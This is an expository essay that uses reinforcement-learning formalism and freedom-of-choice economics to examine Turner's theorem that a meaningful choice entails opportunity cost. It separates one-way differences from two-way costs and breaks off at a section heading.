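# Does meaningful choice over a finite horizon entail opportunity cost?

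## The question and the tools needed to state it

In economics, the opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative that the chooser gives up. Someone who spends an evening reading can't spend the same evening at the cinema. For an agent that acts step by step in an environment and can choose between different futures, the corresponding question is whether moving towards one goal always leaves it less able to achieve some other goal. Everyday experience suggests that it does, but people have limited time, so it isn't obvious whether the loss comes from choosing itself or from the time limit.

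The question already arises in a world with three places, C, P and G. An agent at C has to move to either P or G. From P or G, it can stay where it is or return to C, but it can't move directly between P and G. If the agent goes from C to G, it can still reach P later, but this will take at least three steps in total instead of the one it would have taken to go there directly.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University working on the safety of AI agents, used this small world in 2020 to illustrate a theorem about opportunity cost. In Turner's informal description, an action has opportunity cost when it makes the agent more able to achieve one goal but less able to achieve another. The theorem is that opportunity cost exists in an environment if and only if some state has more than one "possibility", Turner's word for a complete future that the agent can bring about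 from that state. The "only if" half is nearly trivial, because an agent with a single future has nothing to give up. It is more surprising that a single real choice, anywhere in the environment, is enough to create opportunity cost. Turner concluded that a world without opportunity cost is conceivable but dull, because nobody in it has any choices.

Turner added a remark that has turned out to be harder to state precisely than the theorem. An agent can't be in two places at once, so moving towards one future means moving away from another. "Equivalently", Turner wrote, the theorem assumes that the agent is not infinitely farsighted. An infinitely farsighted agent could, in a sense, be in "more than one place at the same time", a reading that Turner credited to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. The three-state world illustrates this. Suppose a reward counts the same however late it comes. Then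 the agent can spend a thousand steps at G, walk over to P and stay there forever, and the thousand steps are negligible compared with the eternity that follows. On this view, choice has an opportunity cost only because the agent's view of the future has a limit. Whether that is right depends on what "choice", "cost" and "limit" mean, and defining them requires some vocabulary.

### States, goals and the best an agent can do

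The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with agents that learn from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the usual definitions.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the example, "the agent is at C" is a state. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as "go to P". What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In the general model, an action determines only the probabilities of the possible next states. For example, on an icy road, "go to G" might land the agent at G four times in five and at P otherwise. Turner's theorem is about a simpler case, with finitely many states and actions whose outcomes are certain. *Optimal Farsighted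 Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) had already set up this case.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. "From C go to G, at G stay, at P go back to C" is a policy. The agent has two options in each state of the three-state world, so there are eight policies. These policies are *stationary*, meaning that the agent takes the same action every time it is in a given state.

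A *reward function* gives each state a number. For example, a reward of 1 at P and 0 at C and G represents the goal of spending time at P. Chi and colleagues assign rewards to pairs of states and actions and treat the reward function as part of the process. Turner assigns them to states alone and leaves the reward function out of the environment. This separation lets us state the question, because we can hold the environment fixed and see which of all possible goals a given step helps and which it hurts.

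The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Turner calls an agent *farsighted* when its γ is near 1, because it gives the future more weight.

The discount factor can change what the agent ought to do. Suppose the reward is 1 at G and 3 at P, and the agent starts at G. If it stays, its discounted future rewards add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). If it crosses to P, it gets nothing for the step it spends at C and 3 for every step after that, for a discounted total of 3γ²/(1−γ). Crossing is better exactly when γ > 1/3, so an agent with γ = 0.2 should stay at G forever, and one with γ = 0.9 should leave at once.

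The last tool is the *optimal value* of a state for a given goal, which is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from that state under any policy. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal gives reward 1 at P. From P the agent can stay put and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From C it arrives one step later and collects 9, and from G it arrives two steps later and collects 8.1. If the reward is at C instead, the agent can't stay there, so it has to leave and return, collecting a reward every second step.

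| Goal (reward 1 at one place, 0 elsewhere) | Optimal value at C | at P | at G |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| G | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| C | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

An agent at C has to pick between the last two columns. For the first goal the step to G leaves it 1.9 worse off than the step to P would, and for the second goal it is the other way round. For the third goal the step makes no difference at all. (So the theorem had better be a claim about *some* goal. It would be false as a claim about every goal.)

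### Why optimal value measures ability

Turner calls optimal value in this role "attainable utility". It describes what the agent could achieve for a goal from where it stands, whether or not it is pursuing that goal. An agent that has settled at G and means to stay there collects nothing for the goal P, but its optimal value for P is still 8.1 because it could leave G and pursue P. This is roughly what people mean when they say someone is able to do something they have no intention of doing. Turner measures an agent's power, meaning its ability to achieve goals in general, by averaging optimal value over a wide range of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the doctoral dissertation that grew out of this work, uses the same quantity to penalise an agent for changing its ability to complete tasks other than its own.

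The reading assumes an agent that knows its environment and plans perfectly, which affects what counts as a cost. An agent without that knowledge or skill might fail to find the way from G to P, and then 8.1 overstates what it can do.

The numbers also have no common unit across goals. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every optimal value by ten, but the agent is no more capable than before. We can compare 8.1 with 10 in the first row of the table because both belong to the same goal, but comparing a number in the first row with one in the third can't show that the agent is "better at" P than at C.

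Optimal value also includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies. Of the 10 points at P, 1 is for being there now, and it's a little odd to call that an ability. Turner subtracts this reward when measuring power, because the agent has no control over where it is now. The reward still counts toward opportunity cost, which is reasonable because an agent at C controls whether it will be at P or at G one step later.

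### Two kinds of finite horizon

"Finite horizon" can mean two quite different things, and the answer to the main question may depend on which one is in play.

One is a fixed deadline, where the agent acts for H steps, its rewards over those steps count in full, and nothing afterwards counts. Chi and colleagues define a policy here as a list of H rules, one for each step, because the best action in a given state can depend on how much time remains. The example with 1 at G and 3 at P shows why. With one move left, an agent at G should stay, since staying earns 1 and stepping to C earns nothing. With two moves left, it should cross through C to P, which earns 3 instead of the 2 it would get by staying.

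Chatterjee and Doyen (2018) give a more extreme case in *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon*. From the starting point, an agent can follow loops of 6, 10 and 15 steps, which earn nothing, or take an exit worth 1 to a place where every further step loses points. With a deadline of 32 steps, the best plan is to follow each loop exactly once, which takes 31 steps, and take the exit on the last step. No stationary policy can do this, because the agent has to make a different choice each time it returns to the starting point.

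The other kind of horizon comes from discounting. A discounted sum of rewards runs on forever, but it equals the expected total reward from a process that a lottery ends with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the agent does. A reward due t steps from now reaches the agent only if the process survives t lotteries, which happens with probability γ^t. Weighting each reward by this probability gives the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, state the equivalence in this form and trace it to Martin Puterman's textbook on decision processes. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the same lottery as a constant risk of falling into a "death" state that has no rewards and no way out.

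Under the lottery, the process runs for 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) steps on average. Chi and colleagues call this the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies more than 10 steps ahead. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead puts the horizon at the point where half the weight remains, which is 7 steps ahead at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. It also gives a rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. That seems reasonable as a rough guide, but a reward 50 steps away keeps nearly 8% of its weight for such an agent, so a large enough reward at that distance would change what the agent should do now.

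Writers disagree about whether discounted processes have an infinite horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, like most textbooks, says they do, because the task never formally ends. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats them as a special case of the finite horizon and regards the usual label as a mistake. The mathematics is the same either way, but the second description is more helpful for asking whether limited time gives choices an opportunity cost, because it presents the discounting agent as one that will run out of time and doesn't know when.

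Dewanto and Gallagher also list another reading of γ, as a plain preference for earlier rewards, where (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate of about 11% per step at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. On that reading the process never ends, and the agent gives later rewards less weight. They also point out that the lottery reading is limited because it requires the risk of ending to be the same everywhere. If G were more dangerous than P, a single γ could not represent the difference.

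In some problems, it matters a great deal whether the end is certain or a matter of chance. Chatterjee and Doyen cite the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the players know which round is the last, betrayal is the only rational strategy, because neither has a reason to hold back in the final round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Cooperation becomes possible when any round might be the last, because the players always have future gains to protect.

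Something similar might happen to opportunity cost. With γ strictly between 0 and 1, every later step keeps some weight, so a difference between two futures counts however late it appears. A deadline gives every step after it zero weight. An agent at C on the last step that counts can still go to P or to G, and these are still different futures, but neither can earn or lose anything for any goal, so the choice has no opportunity cost. Turner's theorem assumes stationary policies and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so it applies to an agent whose horizon comes from discounting and doesn't settle the matter for an agent with a deadline.

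## When a choice is meaningful

Turner's theorem is about states with more than one possible future. A state can have two actions without having two futures, because both actions may have the same result. Suppose an agent at C can walk or run to G, and arrives on the next step either way. Turner's reward functions depend only on where the agent is, so none of them can reward running more than walking. Turner calls an action superfluous if another action available in the same state has the same result, and ignores such actions when comparing environments.

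Different policies can also produce the same future. The three-state world of C, P and G has eight policies, but an agent starting at C has only four possible futures. It can go to P and stay there, go back and forth between C and P, or do either of these with G instead of P. Each policy includes an instruction for a state the agent never visits, so changing that instruction has no effect.

### Where the agent spends its time

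To compare futures, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the *visit distribution*, a list with one number for each state. For a given policy and starting point, the number for state s is

Pr(in s at step 0) + γ · Pr(in s at step 1) + γ² · Pr(in s at step 2) + …

When actions have deterministic outcomes, every probability here is 0 or 1, so visiting a state at step t adds γ^t to the number for that state.

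Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 starts at P, walks through C to G and stays there. Its visit distribution assigns 1 to P for the visit at step 0, 0.9 to C for the visit at step 1, and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 to G for all later visits. The plan's value for a goal is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward at that state. A reward of 1 at G and nothing elsewhere gives 8.1, which is the optimal value found earlier for that goal at P. A reward of 2 at C, −1 at P and 1 at G gives 1.8 − 1 + 8.1 = 8.9. The visit distribution is the same in both calculations because it depends on the plan and not on the goal.

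The three numbers add up to 10, and Turner and colleagues prove that the total is 1/(1−γ) for every plan. The agent therefore has a fixed amount of discounted time and can only decide where to spend it. If two plans have different visit distributions, each gives some state more time than the other does, and a reward in that state favours that plan. So when an agent has exactly two plans, any difference in their visits makes each the better one for some goal.

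### The same visits in a different order

Suppose the agent has a deadline instead of a discount factor. It starts at C and has time for four visits, counting the start, none of them discounted. It could go C, P, C, G or C, G, C, P. Both routes visit C twice and P and G once each, so every reward function on states gives them the same total, and no goal of this kind gives the agent a reason to prefer one route.

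Discounting usually removes the tie. At γ = 0.9, the visit to P has weight 0.9 on the first route and 0.729 on the other, so a reward at P is worth more on the first route, which reaches P earlier.

In odd cases, two different plans give every state the same weight. Suppose an agent at S can go to X or to Y, that X leads only to Y, and that at Y the agent can stay or go to X. The agent could pass through X once and then stay at Y, or go to Y first and then alternate between X and Y forever. At γ ≈ 0.618, the solution of γ + γ² = 1, both plans give S a weight of 1, X a weight of 0.618 and Y a weight of 1. An agent with exactly this discount factor gets the same total from both plans, whatever the rewards are. The first plan gives X more weight than the second if γ is smaller, and less if γ is larger. Turner and colleagues avoid this coincidence by treating a visit distribution as a function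 of γ, so two plans count as the same only if their visits agree at every discount factor. When outcomes are certain, that happens only if both plans put the agent in the same state at every step.

### Plans that are never strictly best

Two plans can have different visits without both being worth having. For example, suppose an agent starts at A in a world with two states, A and B. In either state it can stay or cross to the other, and γ = 0.5.

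| Plan | Discounted time at A | at B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 2 | 0 |
| Cross to B and stay there | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate between A and B | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The numbers for alternating are one third of the numbers for staying plus two thirds of the numbers for leaving. For any reward function, the value of alternating is therefore a weighted average of the values of the other two plans, so it can't exceed both. If the reward at A is higher, the agent should stay, and if the reward at B is higher, it should cross and not come back. If the rewards are equal, all three plans tie, which is the best alternating can do. Turner and colleagues call such a plan *dominated*, meaning that no reward function and discount factor make it strictly better than all the alternatives. Changing γ doesn't make alternating strictly better, because the weights become γ/(1+γ) on staying and 1/(1+γ) on leaving.

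Whether a plan is dominated depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent couldn't stay at B, alternating would be the only way to keep visiting B, so it would be strictly best for an agent rewarded only there. For the same reason, going back and forth in the three-state world is the best plan for an agent rewarded only at C.

Chance can also produce dominated options. On the icy road from the earlier example, an agent that leaves C for G ends up at P one time in five. At γ = 0.9, if it stays wherever it lands, its expected discounted visits are 1 at C, 1.8 at P and 7.2 at G. This is a one-to-four mixture of the visits from going to P for certain and going to G for certain. An agent that can already choose either destination therefore gains nothing, for any goal, from an extra option that picks between them at random.

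Leaving out dominated plans can shorten the list of options, but it can't reduce a real choice to a single plan. If two plans differ, they differ in the time spent in some state. The best plans are those that spend the most time in that state if it is rewarded, and the least if it is penalised. No plan is in both groups, and small extra rewards elsewhere can break ties within each group, so at least two plans are each strictly best for some goal. Counting dominated plans therefore doesn't change whether a choice meets Turner's condition of "more than one possibility".

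### Why counting options isn't enough

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure how much freedom of choice a menu of options offers. The best-known result comes from Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They imposed three axioms on any ranking of menus by freedom:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
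- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. Suppose the options are ways to travel. {bus} and {train} tie by the first axiom, so {bus, tram} and {train, tram} also tie, because we have added the same option to both. Swapping one option at a time makes all menus of two tie, then all menus of three, and so on. {bus, train} offers more freedom than {bus}, and adding the tram to both shows that a menu of three offers more freedom than a menu of two. The same reasoning applies to larger menus, so the ranking depends only on the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves described counting as a "naive principle".

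Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested which of the axioms matters most by weakening the others. If adding an option is only required not to reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If, in addition, comparisons have to hold when options are added but not when they are removed, the ranking can also count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. No other rankings appear, so the result depends mostly on the axiom that all single options are alike. Foster reads the theorem as describing how little anyone can say about freedom when they have no way to tell the options apart. Counting options would be reasonable in that situation.

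 Usually, though, people do know something about their options.

Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom by imagining his walk home from the office. Under that axiom, being allowed only to hop on one leg offers as much freedom as being allowed only to walk normally, which Sen found absurd because he would much rather walk. The axiom about pairs has a similar problem, since permission to hop adds very little for someone who can already walk. Near-identical options are another difficulty, because a town with a red bus and a blue bus on the same route scores as high as a town with a bus and a train.

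Pattanaik and Xu later took account of diversity by proposing a ranking that groups similar options and counts the groups, so the two buses count once. In *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, Lahiri (2001) showed that this is the only ranking that satisfies a set of three axioms. One of them is still that all single-option menus are equal, so the new ranking solves the problem of the buses but doesn't address Sen's complaint about hopping.

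### Options that someone could reasonably want

In another response, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed that a new option adds freedom if and only if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. This is close to Turner's test for dominated plans, but it uses reasonable preferences instead of reward functions.

It also conflicts directly with the claim that all single options offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} then increases freedom, and adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing. So {walk} offers as much freedom as {walk, hop}, which offers more than {hop}. But if all single options offer equal freedom, {walk} can't offer more than {hop}. We can't keep both claims, and Sen's example suggests that we should reject the equality.

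In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu develop the idea into a way of comparing any two menus. They call an option essential to a menu if removing it would reduce freedom. On one natural reading, an option is essential when it is best on the menu for at least one reasonable preference. To compare two menus, they pool the options, find which are essential to the pool, and count how many of those each menu contains. If every option is always essential, this is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule.

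The rule can produce a cyclic ranking. Suppose everyone prefers a new bicycle to any of three old ones, while tastes differ about everything else, including two guitars. The rule ranks the three old bicycles above the two guitars, by three to two, and the two guitars above the new bicycle, by two to one. But it also ranks the new bicycle above the three old ones, because none of them is essential once the new one is available. Puppe and Xu conclude that a satisfactory ranking probably needs more information than which options are essential. The rule also takes no account of how similar options are, so the red bus and the blue bus both count if each is somebody's favourite.

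These problems matter less for Turner's question, which is whether an agent has a real choice at all, not how much freedom it has. The part of the debate that helps answer it is the test for whether an option adds anything. Two examples show how this test works.

Foster describes a film-goer who wants dance scenes and no fights on some nights, and the reverse on others. The film-goer ranks four films in opposite orders in the two moods. A menu of the two films at the ends of the ranking is still better than a menu of the two in the middle, because it contains the favourite for either mood. Like the middle films, the plan of alternating between A and B is never the top choice when both extremes are available.

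The other example comes from Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*. Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. Joe's taste for risk varies with mood, but in every mood it is worse to end up £2 poorer with no ticket than never to have bought one. Next to the option of not buying, then, the £2 loss adds nothing. Next to the option of keeping the ticket it does add something, because in a cautious mood Joe would rather take the loss than hold the gamble. (People who are unsure what they will want later have a reason to keep such options open.)

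### Meaningful for which goals?

In all these cases, whether a choice is meaningful depends on which preferences or goals we consider. Foster shows that with a single known preference, only the best option on each menu matters. As the range of possible preferences grows, more options matter, and when every ordering is possible, Foster's way of scoring menus amounts to counting the options on each one.

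The world of A and B follows the same pattern. For an agent rewarded only at B, only crossing to B and staying there matters. If we consider all reward functions on states, staying at A matters too. If a goal can assign any number to each complete course of events, even alternating between A and B is strictly best for some goal. One such goal gives 1 to perpetual alternation and 0 to everything else.

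So the definition has to include the goals. **A choice is meaningful relative to a class of goals if at least one goal in the class gives two of the options different values.** For discounted rewards on states, this means the two options have different visit distributions. The table applies the definition to three pairs of options and three classes of goals.

| Options | Discounted rewards on states | Undiscounted rewards on states, up to a deadline | Any utility function on complete courses of events |
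|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or run from C to G | No | No | Only if the description includes the agent's actions |
| Visit C, P, C, G or C, G, C, P | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stay at A or alternate with B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chi and colleagues attach rewards to state-action pairs. This convention would change the first row, because a goal could then reward the act of running.

The definition is weaker than Jones and Sugden's test. Under the definition, choosing between walking and hopping is meaningful relative to reasonable preferences, because none of those preferences is indifferent between the two, even though they all favour walking. When the class contains every reward function on states, the definition and the test agree, because for any two plans with different state visits, each is better than the other under some reward function.

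Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, uses "meaningful" more strictly, for choices that express the chooser's values. In Edelman's example, Janet takes a miserable job to feed her children. Her choice is meaningful in this sense if she values taking responsibility for her family and was looking for ways to do so, but not if she was desperate for any job at all. By the definition used here, her choice is meaningful in both cases, because taking the job and turning it down lead to different futures. This definition also doesn't assume that the chooser has competing values.

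The class of all reward functions includes one that rewards parking in the left-hand space but not in the identical space beside it. The choice between the spaces therefore counts as meaningful if the model has a separate state for each, but it disappears if the modeller merges them into one state. This is the same problem as with the red and blue buses. We can't settle it mathematically, because the modeller has to decide which differences the states should record before counting visits.

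## What counts as an opportunity cost

Economists define the opportunity cost of a choice as the value of the best alternative the chooser gave up, judged by the chooser's own preferences. Turner uses the term for a comparison between goals. A choice can have an opportunity cost in one sense but not the other, and even the economists' definition is harder to apply than it sounds.

Ferraro and Taylor (2005), in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, asked 199 economists and doctoral students at a conference in Philadelphia a textbook question. Someone wins a ticket to see Eric Clapton and can't resell it. Bob Dylan is playing the same night and is the winner's next-best option. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and the winner would pay up to $50 to see him. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton?

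| Answer | Share of respondents | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25.1% | The Clapton ticket is free |
| $10 | 21.6% | Dylan is worth $50 and costs $40 |
| $40 | 25.6% | The cost is the price of the Dylan ticket |
| $50 | 27.6% | The cost is what Dylan is worth to the winner |

Ferraro and Taylor's answer is $10, because the winner gives up $50 of enjoyment but also avoids spending $40. It was the least popular answer, and the share of respondents who chose each of the four answers was close to what random guessing would produce. Respondents who had taught introductory economics did no better than the rest. In a trial run, one professor who taught microeconomics to doctoral students reached $10 only after picking all three of the other answers. Ferraro and Taylor put much of the blame on textbooks. Only two of the nine they examined had examples in which the alternative had costs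 as well as benefits.

Potter and Sanders (2012), in a reply also titled *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, defended the profession by arguing that economists have no agreed method of accounting for opportunity cost, and that each of the four answers is defensible under some method. A reader's comment on *Do economists understand the concept of opportunity cost?* (2012), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the reply, shows how two methods can differ on the cost and agree on the decision. Let X be what the Clapton concert is worth to the winner. On the net method the cost is $10, so the winner should see Clapton if X > 10. On the gross method the cost is $50, but the winner keeps the $40, so the winner should see Clapton if X + 40 > 50, which is the same condition.

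Ferraro and Taylor had already considered the gross method and pointed out that it can't explain the answers of $40 and $0, which together made up half the sample. They also tried a version of the question without the disputed term, asking how much the winner would have to value Clapton to choose that concert. This time 15 of 34 people answered $10. The share of correct answers doubled, so the ambiguity probably explains part of the original result, but it can't explain why more than half still got the new question wrong. (With only 34 people, neither conclusion is very firm.)

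### A value or a difference

A joke by the economist Yoram Bauman illustrates another problem. Someone offers you one of two identical packets of sweets, each worth 75 cents to you. Taking one means giving up the other, so your gain after opportunity cost is zero and the offer seems worthless. Knowledge Problem's *Alchian and Allen, Opportunity Cost, and the Kid in the Candy Store* responds by distinguishing being given the right to choose from making the choice. The right is worth as much as the best item on offer, here 75 cents. Choosing between the packets then costs nothing, because they are identical.

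The value of the right to choose corresponds to optimal value. Both are the value of the best available option, so a new option cannot reduce them. The joke works only if the cost is the whole value of the other packet. If the cost is instead the difference the choice makes, it is zero for identical packets. Turner's notion is also based on differences.

Economists also have their own theorem that choosing involves a cost. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) derive it from axioms based on Ludwig von Mises's account of human action. In their system, a person performs exactly one action at a time and each action serves exactly one end, so if two available actions serve different ends, at least one end goes unmet. They define the opportunity cost as the highest-ranked unmet end.

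Their example is Robinson Crusoe, who decides to build a boat. He could instead have gathered food, fished from the shore or built another net. He gives up three actions but only two ends, because the net and the boat both serve the end of acquiring equipment. His opportunity cost is whichever of those two ends he ranks higher. His choice doesn't reveal that ranking, so two Crusoes who behave identically can have different opportunity costs.

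This theorem doesn't depend on a limited lifespan. Time in the Crusoe model has no last moment, and Crusoe still has to give something up whenever he has two ends to choose from. But the theorem establishes only that an end goes unmet at that moment. Crusoe may be able to fish from the shore the next day, and the theorem doesn't imply that building the boat made him any worse at it, which is the further loss that Turner's notion concerns.

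In *Choice and Opportunity Costs* (listed by the Review of Economic Studies in November 2025), Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü treat opportunity cost as an option instead of a value. The cost of the chosen option is what the agent would have chosen if it were unavailable, and the cost of every other option is the chosen one. The agent has preferences over pairs of an option and its cost, so costs affect what the agent wants to choose. Because the choice also determines the costs, Manzini and colleagues look for choices that are consistent with both.

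In their model, an agent with orderly preferences can make choices that go round in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers:

- a film at the cost of a concert to a concert at the cost of a film
- a concert at the cost of a book to a book at the cost of a concert
- a book at the cost of a film to a film at the cost of a book.

These preferences involve six different pairs, so they fit into a single consistent ranking. But the agent will choose the film over the concert, the concert over the book and the book over the film. Manzini and colleagues give an extra condition that rules out such cycles. They argue that even when it holds, the utility the agent maximises isn't a straightforward measure of the agent's welfare.

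People seem to care about what they gave up. *Beware of Good Alternatives* (Odermatt, Sisso and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with real and hypothetical choices in which opportunity cost made people less happy with what they had chosen. Turner's reward functions can't represent this unless the state records the options the agent turned down.

### Comparing goals instead of options

The economists' definition holds the chooser's preferences fixed and compares options. Turner's holds two options fixed and compares goals.

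In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, an agent at C that wants to spend its time at G steps there and has an optimal value of 10. Stepping to P would have left it with 8.1. An economist using the gross method would call 8.1 the opportunity cost of the step, but the agent has lost nothing by its own standards, since it took the better option. Turner's notion instead uses a goal that the agent doesn't have. For the goal of spending time at P, stepping to P gives 10 and stepping to G gives 8.1, so the step to G lowers the value attainable for that goal by 1.9.

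A perfectly rational agent can therefore incur Turner's kind of cost without reason to regret it. The cost matters to someone who may later want the agent to pursue another goal, or to an agent that is unsure what it will want. We also can't subtract the loss for P from the gain for G to get an overall cost, because the two aren't measured in a common unit.

Turner's informal description, that an action makes the agent more able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another, doesn't specify what the agent's ability is more or less *than*. In a comment under the original post, Turner gave a formal definition that supplies the comparison. Write V\*(s, R) for the optimal value of state s under the reward function R. Opportunity cost exists at a state if the agent can move from it to two states, s₁ and s₂, such that

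V\*(s₁, R) ≠ V\*(s₂, R) for some R.

This is weaker than the informal description because it requires only one goal for which the two states differ. It doesn't require a second goal for which the difference is reversed.

The weaker definition also makes the main question too easy. If the options are actions, and we value each one by the best the agent can do afterwards, the weaker definition is equivalent to the definition of a meaningful choice, so meaningful choice entails opportunity cost by definition. The more interesting question is whether a meaningful choice must also satisfy the informal description.

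Meaningful choice over a finite horizon does not always entail opportunity cost. Suppose a traveller can choose between two train tickets at the same price. The open ticket is valid on the morning and evening trains, and the restricted ticket is valid only on the morning train. Suppose also that, for any goal, all that matters is which train the traveller takes. Then no goal makes the restricted ticket better. The open ticket is better if the goal is to travel in the evening, and the tickets are equally good if the goal is to travel in the morning.

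In a **one-way difference**, one option leaves the agent better able to reach some goals and no less able to reach any. In a **two-way opportunity cost**, each option leaves the agent better able to reach some goal than the other option does. The ticket example is a one-way difference, and the choice between P and G is a two-way opportunity cost. Turner's formal definition covers both cases, but his informal description fits only the choice between P and G.

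The distinction matters because an agent can avoid the loss in a one-way difference by taking the better option. A traveller who takes the open ticket is at least as well placed for every goal. With a two-way cost, every option leaves the agent less able to reach some goal than another option would have. Turner's theorem also holds for two-way costs when the goals are discounted rewards on states, but the ticket example shows that this depends on the kind of goal and isn't true of choice in general.

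### The inclusion test

A goal here can be any utility function u on outcomes. Let A be the set of outcomes the agent can still bring about after taking one option, and B the set it can still bring about after taking the other. Both sets are finite and nonempty. The value of an option under u is the highest utility in its set, since the agent can pick the best outcome that remains.

**There is a two-way opportunity cost exactly when neither set contains the other.**

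To prove this, suppose first that B contains A. Then the best outcome in A is also available in B, so B is at least as good as A for every utility function, and there is no two-way cost. The same argument works if A contains B.

If neither set contains the other, then A has an outcome a that isn't in B, and B has an outcome b that isn't in A. A utility function that gives 1 to a and 0 to everything else has value 1 for A and 0 for B, while one that gives 1 to b and 0 to everything else has value 0 for A and 1 for B. Each option is therefore better for some goal, which completes the proof.

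If the two sets are equal, the choice makes no difference to any goal. If one set contains everything in the other plus something extra, the choice makes a one-way difference. The table shows the highest utility available in each of three small sets for three simple goals.

| Goal | {x} | {x, y} | {x, z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for x, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for y, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
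| 1 for z, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The choice between {x, y} and {x} is the choice between the tickets, where x is the morning train and y is the evening train. The larger set is better for the goal y and is not worse for any goal, because the agent can always ignore y and take x. The choice between {x, y} and {x, z} has a cost either way, because taking {x, y} gives up z and taking {x, z} gives up y. An agent that likes x best will be indifferent between these two sets, but the cost remains for other goals.

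Whether a choice has a two-way cost doesn't depend on how many outcomes each option leads to. If one option leads only to x, and the other leads to a thousand outcomes that don't include x, the choice still has a two-way cost, because the second option is worse for an agent that wants x.

The result depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a goal can depend on which ticket the traveller used, perhaps because the traveller collects restricted tickets. Then "morning train on an open ticket" and "morning train on a restricted ticket" are different outcomes. The two sets of outcomes no longer overlap, so the one-way difference becomes a two-way cost. The same happens whenever each outcome includes a full record of how the agent got there, since two different actions never lead to the same record.

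Turner's reward functions can similarly distinguish two routes that later lead to all the same places, because a function can reward the state the agent enters immediately after its choice.

### A goal and its opposite

If each option leads to a single lottery over outcomes, one-way differences can't arise, as long as any utility function is allowed and goals value lotteries by their expected utility. Let p and q be two different lotteries, where p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities they give to outcome i. Take the utility function u = p − q, which gives each outcome i the utility p(i) − q(i). The expected utility of p minus that of q is then

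Σ (p(i) − q(i)) · u(i) = Σ (p(i) − q(i))².

This is a sum of squares, and at least one square is positive because the lotteries differ. So p ranks above q under u. The opposite goal, −u, reverses every comparison, so q ranks above p under it.

For example, suppose p gives x and y a probability of 0.5 each, while q gives x a probability of 0.2, y 0.5 and z 0.3. Then u is 0.3 for x, 0 for y and −0.3 for z. The expected utility of p is 0.15 and that of q is −0.03. If the signs of u are reversed, the expected utility of p is −0.15 and that of q is 0.03, so q is better.

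The argument fails when an option leaves the agent with further choices. For example, {x, y} is better than {x} under a goal that gives 1 to y and 0 to x. Under the opposite goal, which gives −1 to y and 0 to x, {x} is no better than {x, y}, because an agent with both outcomes available can choose x and also get 0. One-way differences like this are possible because an agent never has to use an extra option.

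If the agent can choose among several lotteries after each option, the inclusion test needs a small change. Suppose one option leads to a fair coin toss between x and y, and the other lets the agent pick x or y. The coin toss isn't in the set {x for certain, y for certain}, so neither option's set contains the other's. But the coin toss isn't better under any goal, because an average of two utilities can't exceed the larger of them. The random option on the icy road added nothing for the same reason.

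The solution is to add to each set every random mixture of its lotteries, and then compare the enlarged sets. A mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of its lotteries, so it can't exceed the best of them. If one enlarged set contains the other, the set it came from is therefore at least as good for every goal. If one set has a lottery outside the other enlarged set, then by a standard result in geometry a flat surface (a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions) separates the lottery from that enlarged set. The coefficients in the surface's equation define a utility function that ranks the lottery above everything in that enlarged set. So there is a two-way cost exactly when neither enlarged set contains the other.

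### Which goals to include

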